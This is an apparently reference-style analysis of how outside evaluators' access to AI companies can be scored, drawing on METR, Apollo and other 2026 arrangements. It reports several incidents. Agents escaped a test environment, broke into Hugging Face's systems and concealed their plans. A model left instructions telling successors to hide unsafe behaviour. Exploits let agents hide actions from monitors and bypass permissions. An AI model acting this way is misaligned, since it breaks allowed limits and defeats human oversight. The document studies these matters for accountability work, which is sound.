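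Companies could also leave the pilot without a public announcement at any point before they approved the use of their information. This may have made them more willing to join, but it could bias the results. Suppose eight companies start, four of them have a serious problem, and two of those four leave. The public report would then show a serious problem at two of six companies, or 33%, when the true figure is 50%. METR does not say that any company left. It has also named Amazon as a partner in a pilot, but this could refer to a later exercise that METR lists for August to October 2026, so it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew.

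METR also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. A strict editor might have cut the same claims, but readers can't tell which ones METR would have cut if it had not needed the companies' cooperation.

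### How comparable the access was

The common protocol removed several differences that make pre-release tests hard to compare. All four companies gave METR their most capable internal models instead of choosing a convenient product, and included the raw chain of thought. The assessment covered the same four weeks for each company, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies also followed the same approval process, and none could veto the final report.

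This makes the types of access comparable, but not the amounts. Two companies could both provide "information about monitoring" even if one sent a short description and the other sent error rates, examples and the names of staff who would answer questions. The dates of the assessment also don't show how long METR could query each model. A scorer would need a table for each company showing what METR requested, what it received and when, and what the company refused.

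Counts of incidents are especially hard to compare. A company that watches its agents closely and shares everything with METR can report more incidents than one that looks less carefully, even if its agents behave better. If one company has 20 incidents, catches 80% of them and shares all of those, METR would hear of 16. If another has 40, catches 20% and shares half of those, METR would hear of four, even though that company had twice as many incidents.

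METR had extra evidence about Anthropic from a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company attacking its systems for monitoring agents. The Frontier Risk Report drew on this exercise, so Anthropic's safeguards received a kind of scrutiny that the common protocol did not require for the other companies. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

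METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get all four to take part, but it also makes the report more useful as a model for collecting comparable data than as a source of scores. A future edition could compare the companies only on the access they gave.

### What investigators need after an incident

After an incident, evaluators need to find out what a model did and why. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

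Later that month METR proposed terms for outside investigations of such incidents. It said investigators should be able to run every model involved to see whether it behaves the same way in similar situations. They would also need interviews with staff, and either complete transcripts or working copies of the environments. METR said they should be able to search the training data with automated classifiers, to learn how often the model had done something similar during training. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested training models without parts of the data and comparing their behaviour.

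These requests follow from the questions METR wants answered. Transcripts may be enough to establish what an agent did and whether it deceived anyone. But investigators have to run the agent again to find out whether it would have done something worse under other conditions, and they need information about training to trace the behaviour to its causes. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

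OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate the attack. Their report, published in August, shows how far their access fell short of METR's proposal.

| METR's proposal | Access in the investigation |
|---|---|
| ability to run every model involved | no ability to query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers |
| complete records or working environments for the relevant incidents | a scope limited to one week |
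| study of how training led to the behaviour | causes of the behaviour excluded from the agreed scope |
| weeks or months for a full investigation | six days on site |

The one-week limit was important because the agents had been breaking into other systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own technical report covered the whole period, but in less depth, so outsiders could examine one week in detail and had to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

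OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a defensible precaution with a model that had just helped attack another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model to see how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. Because the model was encrypted, OpenAI may still be able to let investigators test it later in a secure environment.

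Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers at first had only two of the six days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they used the visits to review more data and run more experiments because the earlier data had been inadequate. A score based on the original agreement would be too low, but one based on the final total would hide that the researchers had to plan their work around two days.

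The investigators also lacked the time to read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI paid for the tokens, which METR valued at about $400,000. Some of these agents ran on models similar to those involved in the attack. The AI analysis only partly made up for the lack of time. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that it was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

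METR's 91-page report revealed alarming details about how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to conceal them. Without it, the public would have had to depend on OpenAI's account. Some critics argued that METR should have withdrawn once it learned that it could not study the origins of the attack, because its name lent credibility to an investigation on OpenAI's terms. They are right that the report can't be evidence about causes, and its scope should be stated clearly, but it is still worth having.

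### Fitting access to a purpose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, says that access should fit the purpose of an assessment. This is sensible up to a point. For example, METR needed a capable model, enough computing power and information about the company to answer its questions about AI research, and access to gradients might have added little.

The developer often helps to set the purpose against which access is judged. OpenAI's agreement with METR covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack on Hugging Face. Six days and one week's records might be rated as fairly good access for that narrow purpose, but they were plainly inadequate for the purpose in METR's July proposal, which included finding the causes. If scorers judge access only against the agreed purpose, a developer can raise its score by agreeing to fewer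 questions.

To prevent this, a scorer could record both the questions the evaluator planned to investigate before negotiations and the questions in the final agreement. If an evaluator proposes ten questions and the developer accepts six, access that is sufficient for those six fits the agreed purpose completely but covers only 60% of what the evaluator thought necessary. Evaluators might inflate their lists, so they should publish them with reasons and let the developer respond.

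### Access on a given date

Incidents can also change evaluators' existing access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests and into outside organisations' real systems, and that METR is investigating. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations in July 2026 and later resumed them under new conditions. An outside cyber evaluator would have got no access during the suspension, even if Anthropic had granted it freely a month earlier.

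A suspension of this kind may be good safety practice, so a fall in an access score doesn't always reflect badly on the developer. But evaluators still lose access, and an annual average would hide that loss. Scorers should record the start and end dates of each arrangement, along with any suspension and its stated reason, and score the access again if it resumes on different terms.

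## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI said in a post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

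### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

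METR's access is fairly easy to check by comparing it with an internal team's. A scorer could list the systems that a member of the risk assessment teams can open and mark which of them METR can open too. This test would miss anything important that Anthropic kept from both, since METR would still match the internal team perfectly.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. There are ordinary reasons to protect all three, but each exclusion makes some questions harder to answer. Without customer data, METR can study how Anthropic's own agents behave but will struggle to find out how customers misuse Claude. If Anthropic's lawyers ran an incident review, legal privilege could cover parts of it.

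The October terms exclude information about architecture, which was evidence METR relied on in its spring assessment to conclude that models couldn't reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Under these terms, METR would have to test a new Claude model for this ability from the outside or rely on an attestation from Anthropic.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among the grounds for redaction, whereas Reuters says METR can't see them. Both could be true, since METR's staff might come across details of a model's architecture in a system they are allowed to use.

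METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know that METR considered the missing material important, although they couldn't judge who was right. This also gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, because a public complaint could be more embarrassing than the passage itself.

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

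On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet the request for openness about redactions. METR also said its report would describe the scope and limits of its access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

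| Tier | Information | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | more than in the first tier | no approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | none |
| Third | employee-like access | similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

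In September Anthropic announced that it was working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The partnership would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Reuters reports that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty is therefore not in the third tier for now, but Reuters doesn't say which tier it is in or how it is paid. Payment affects independence, so a scorer should record it separately from the tier.

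The tiers work well for building trust between a company and an evaluator, but less well for measuring access, because they grade information and publication rights together. An evaluator can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an academic with an ordinary account sees less than SecureBio but can publish without Anthropic's approval. No tier describes an evaluator who sees nearly everything but needs permission to publish any of it.

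Moving from the first tier to the second gives an evaluator more information and removes the need for approval, but moving to the third mainly adds information. A reader who knew only that an evaluator had gone up one tier couldn't tell whether its right to publish had improved. Separate scores for information and publication would make this clear.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR published two pieces on Anthropic on 5 November. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its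 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

This work overlapped with the October announcement, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that it had begun well before and was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. Its publication terms were also weaker than the new programme's. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The report is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic uses a broad right to redact, but not of how it uses the narrower right announced in October.

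METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered the figure very uncertain and said the true value could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Access to unreleased models affected this estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a figure of 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. An outsider limited to released models would have missed the most recent part of the trend. However, Anthropic's figure is well within METR's uncertainty interval.

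Some of the internal evidence was much less useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. A measure of access that counted every internal source equally would give these polls as much weight as the benchmark data.

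METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for keeping technical details out of the public report, but a weaker one against showing them in confidence to a second independent evaluator, who could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

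METR's other November publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that METR could disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data.

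By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of another section of the same report relied only on Anthropic's internal version. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deeper access. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's own argument has little basis for saying that the company has misjudged a threshold.

The November publications also suggest that an access scale should grade the right to publish conclusions separately from the right to publish evidence. METR had a great deal of freedom to publish its conclusions but much less to publish its evidence. A single "publication" score would average the two, so readers would learn little about either.

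### OpenAI's first exercise and its four assessors

OpenAI had already hosted a smaller embedded exercise from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested its agent monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

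The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a way for agents running in Codex to get around security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Deep access can therefore produce important findings in three weeks, but evaluators may need to return to confirm that the developer has fixed the problems.

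OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose those redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments.

| Assessor | Subject | Access or method described |
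|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of monitoring | checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluations, and records of misbehaviour for that run |
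| Transluce | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own software |

OpenAI said in a post that access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, technical documentation and discussions with researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the post in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations for valuable work, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

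METR's alignment assessment concerns reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. This lets it follow up surprises, which an evaluator who had to list every test in advance couldn't do. But METR can't extend the work to another training run, even if a surprise seems to have started there.

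OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's October proposal for an alignment assessment. According to Mother Jones, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. The footnote helps, but a scorer would need a list of what METR requested and what OpenAI accepted. The agreement on METR's monitoring assessment was also only preliminary, so a scorer should not yet count it as access received.

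### Apollo's terms

Apollo's arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because Apollo has published an account of it and also planned to send six people.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | no end date reported | four months |
| Equipment | Anthropic's hardware and office space | OpenAI's equipment |
| Systems and data | roughly what the risk assessment teams can use | what is relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
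| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo can suggest names |
| Grounds for withholding access | customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | technical infeasibility, security risk, protection of intellectual property |
| Redactions | narrowly defined; METR can dispute them publicly | confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

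OpenAI's grounds for withholding information are broader than Anthropic's, because intellectual property can include training methods, datasets and internal tools as well as a model's architecture. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise, since a document can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive.

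The limits on staff contact are also stricter. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with approved employees, and there must be a record of formal conversations. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These rules give OpenAI some protection against leaks, but they could also deter an employee from reporting that a manager ignored a warning. The private interviews METR has proposed would make such reports easier.

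Apollo can publish information it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the lack of attestation limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it found, subject to redactions. If the logs were outside the agreed period, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's claim.

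The attestation rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and evaluators shouldn't publish rumours as findings. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from staying silent. But combined with the limited scope, the rule could stop Apollo from publishing something true that it can't confirm. The rule's effect therefore depends on how many records Apollo can search.

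Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will set out the questions that Apollo could not assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right will be especially useful to anyone measuring access, because it lets the evaluator report what it did not receive.

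In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with a much narrower scope and called it a step towards employee-level access. The pilot's terms are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI was willing to offer than of what Apollo thought it needed.

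### Whether Goodfire has white-box access

Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be the first public example of outside researchers getting white-box access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues could not find one in January. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which almost certainly means reading activations, to monitor and debug training runs.

Reading some activations would count only as grey-box access. White-box access also requires gradients and weights, which OpenAI's description doesn't mention. Goodfire used the phrase "deep access" in its announcement, which could mean either. A scorer could reasonably record "at least grey-box, possibly white-box" until Goodfire or OpenAI lists what the researchers can do.

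It is also doubtful whether this is an independent evaluation. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Helping a developer find faults during training can be very valuable, but it does not give the public an outside judgement of the finished model.

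If Goodfire does have white-box access, it has the deepest access to the model of any assessor, but it may have the weakest role in holding OpenAI to account. A scale based only on model access would rank it first.

### Employee-level access

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it doesn't match what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce itself said its pilot was not comparable to employee-level access.

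Access to Slack matters because evaluators can't request a document about a problem they don't know exists. If they can search employees' messages, they may come across a complaint about a broken monitor by chance. Access limited to requested documents works best for problems evaluators already suspect.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practices. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

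Starting with a limited scope has some advantages. Slack contains a lot of information unrelated to safety, and AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR's security incidents earlier in the year show that evaluators can also expose data by accident. A team that studies one training run closely may also learn more about it than a team that has access to the whole company but no time to use it.

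The lack of a standard is a weaker defence. Altman's September promise contained one, since OpenAI knows what its employees can see. METR had also published detailed proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had announced terms closer to employee-level access. OpenAI could have called its programme a limited first step towards Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, it linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the promise. He thought this suggested a retreat, but hoped OpenAI would use the pilot to move towards broader access.

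The phrase "employee-level" is imprecise at Anthropic too, because employees don't all have the same access. An engineer on a training team may be able to read code that a member of a risk team can't, and perhaps neither can see legal advice to the chief executive. A developer that uses the phrase should say which job it means. Anthropic does this fairly well by referring to its risk assessment teams, but a published list of accessible systems would be better.

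### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The disagreement grew in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

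Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

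The two accounts may be partly compatible. A reinforcement learning run is one part of one model's training, even if it is the largest OpenAI has done. OpenAI's November post described Apollo's access only for the first of two stages, and Chen also spoke of initial access. OpenAI may have meant to discuss the rest later, while Apollo expected it from the start. Only the agreement or their correspondence could show who was right.

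The scope matters because the four claims Apollo agreed to assess need different evidence. The table shows to what extent data from a single reinforcement learning run would help assess them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Value of data from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | tasks, rewards and transcripts from all relevant training | good for that run, little for other stages |
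| Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion | repeated tests of the model under varied conditions | useful if Apollo can query the run's checkpoints |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | records of how employees and agents used the models | almost none |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | raw reasoning text, monitors, and tests of what the monitors miss | partial |

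"Subversion" here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI had already seen a warning sign during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

The claim about internal use is especially hard to verify because it is a claim that something never happened. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 1,000. But if OpenAI's staff and agents had run a million sessions, as many as 1,000 could still contain an attempt. Apollo would need to search nearly all the records, probably with automated tools, and know how often those tools miss an attempt.

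Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The public would still learn something from that report, because Apollo can explain which missing access prevented a conclusion. The report would not be evidence of whether OpenAI's models are dangerous, so OpenAI could not fairly use it to claim that they are safe.

### Staff time and independence

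Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee does. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

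The staff time available for the embedded projects varies a great deal.

| Project | People | Length | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on monitoring at OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | about 28 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | up to about 104 |

The figure for Apollo assumes that all six people work full time for the whole period. Even if they work half time, Apollo will have nearly twice as much staff time as METR had for its study of Anthropic's research. With that much time, Apollo could examine the material it receives quite thoroughly, though this does not make up for missing records. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on a single question and remained very uncertain about the answer, which supports Krell's view that six people can't cover a whole company.

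Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily contact with staff and records but fits independence much less well, since a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, which experts told Reuters concerned them. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones.

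Some vetting is reasonable when people will handle trade secrets. To protect the evaluator's independence, a developer could reject people only for stated reasons, such as a recent job offer from a competitor, and let the evaluator disclose the number of rejections. An outside body could also assign evaluators so that the developer couldn't favour lenient ones. A scorer should record who chose the evaluating organisation separately from who approved its staff, because a developer might give up one power and keep the other.

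### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI made a similar commitment to independent evaluation by signing the White House accord. Their signing does not show whether evaluators will work inside these companies, what they will see or who will control their reports. A company could satisfy a loosely worded commitment with an outside review of documents.

Google and Meta gave METR deeper access for its spring assessment, but xAI did not take part. The assessment did not give evaluators an ongoing place inside Google or Meta, so a scorer should not treat it as equivalent to METR's arrangement at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI.

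## Scoring the arrangements on one grid

METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI differ in so many terms that it is hard to tell from descriptions alone which evaluator can find out more. A common grid helps because a scorer has to apply the same conditions to both. The grid below is an illustration made for this reference, and no evaluator, developer or government uses it. It has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3. On each dimension, an arrangement gets the highest score whose condition it meets.

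| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | cannot query the model | can query it with its ordinary safeguards | can also read its raw chain of thought and query an earlier checkpoint or a version with fewer safeguards | can also fine-tune it and read its activations |
| Information | public documents only | non-public documents or written answers that the developer selects | original records, such as training data, logs or test results, within an agreed scope | can search internal systems without requesting each record |
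| Time | no working access | 1 to 19 business days | 20 to 59 business days | 60 business days or more |
| Staff and questions | no contact with staff, or no say over the questions | written contact with staff; chooses tests for questions the developer has set | interviews with staff whom the developer approves; sets priorities within an agreed scope | private talks with any relevant employee; can open new questions without permission |
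| Publication | cannot publish findings | can publish if the developer approves the text | can publish conclusions without approval; the developer can redact evidence, and the evaluator can say so | can publish conclusions and evidence without approval or redactions |

A scorer can check each condition in a contract or a report. The 20-day threshold comes from the example in the European Code of Practice. The 60-day threshold, about three months, is arbitrary.

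*Best Practice* is guidance on automated tests of models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Much of it also applies to a grid like this one. It tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, say what they have left out and measure sub-components separately. This grid leaves out the evaluator's skill, independence, funding and security, which need their own scores.

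The grid also breaks the advice about sub-components twice, to keep the example small. Model access combines the model's version with the depth of access to it. The fourth dimension combines contact with staff and freedom to choose questions, and an arrangement gets the lower of the two scores. An arrangement that lets researchers investigate any question but not speak to any employees therefore gets 0. A working version of the grid should split both dimensions.

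### Four arrangements scored

The next table shows how four arrangements scored on the grid as of early December 2026, based on their published terms. A range means the public evidence is consistent with more than one score.

| Dimension | One-week test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Researcher on a public interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | 1–3: had the model; version and depth not yet checked | 1–3: can assess Anthropic's models; versions and depth not disclosed | 2–3: can query checkpoints and read available reasoning; fine-tuning and activations not disclosed | 1: ordinary version only |
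| Information | 0–3: not yet checked | 3: internal systems roughly as open as to the risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | 2: code, datasets, training results and monitoring records within the agreed scope | 0: public documents |
| Time | 1: a week or less | 2–3: access since mid-October at the latest; end date not disclosed | 3: four months agreed; start date not disclosed | 1–3: no fixed end, but the developer can withdraw the model or close the account |
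| Staff and questions | 0–3: not yet checked | 2–3: staff encouraged to share information; right to private interviews not disclosed | 2: OpenAI selects the staff; four agreed claims | 0: free choice of questions but no contact with staff |
| Publication | 0–3: not yet checked | 2: no veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | 2: no veto over conclusions; broader redactions, which Apollo can explain | 3: no approval needed |

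Charnock and colleagues give the length of the Sonnet 4.5 test, but a scorer would need Anthropic's system card and each evaluator's report to fill in the rest of that column. The evidence for METR comes from Reuters and UA.News accounts of Anthropic's announcement. For Apollo, it comes from the terms Mowshowitz quotes and from UA.News, which adds that Apollo did not say when the pilot would begin.

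On these terms, METR is clearly ahead of Apollo only on information. Both score 2 for publication, even though OpenAI has broader grounds for redaction and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it without confirmation. The four-step scale is too coarse to show that difference.

The grid also doesn't capture scope, which needs its own entry. Apollo would get 2 for information even if OpenAI limited it to a single training run, because the condition for that score specifies the kind of records, not how much of the company they cover.

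With equal weights, the averages are 0.4 to 2.6 for the Sonnet 4.5 test, 2.0 to 2.8 for METR, 2.2 to 2.4 for Apollo and 1.0 to 1.4 for the researcher. METR's average could therefore be higher or lower than Apollo's, and the Sonnet 4.5 test could rank almost anywhere. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly warns that two models scoring 83 and 87 on a 100-question benchmark may not differ in ability, because their confidence intervals overlap. The ranges here come from missing facts rather than chance, but they are an equally good reason not to name a winner.

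### How the rule of combination decides the ranking

Complete information would not settle every ranking either. Suppose two arrangements, P and Q, have these scores on four of the dimensions:

| | Model access | Information | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

P resembles a short white-box test with few documents, while Q resembles a longer review of company records by someone with an ordinary account. Which one ranks higher depends on how the scorer combines the numbers.

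| Rule | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 1.5 | 2.0 | Q |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | P |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 1.32 | 1.86 | Q |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | tie |

With the unequal weights, P's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2, and Q's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, P scores higher whenever model access has more than 40% of the total weight.

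A scorer can also ask how often each arrangement would lead across all possible weights. With weights w₁ to w₄ in the order of the table, P leads when

2w₁ > 2w₂ + w₃ + w₄.

If every set of weights is equally likely, this holds 2/9 of the time, or about 22%. Q is therefore the safer choice for someone with no view about the weights. But an evaluator looking for suppressed abilities could reasonably give model access more than half the weight.

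The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide to this problem. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), mainly for indices that rank countries. It treats weighting and aggregation as one step in building an index, followed by a test of how robust the results are. Its worked example uses the Technology Achievement Index to rank the same countries under several weighting and aggregation methods. The handbook covers additive, geometric and non-compensatory aggregation, which differ in how far they let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another.

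### What each rule assumes

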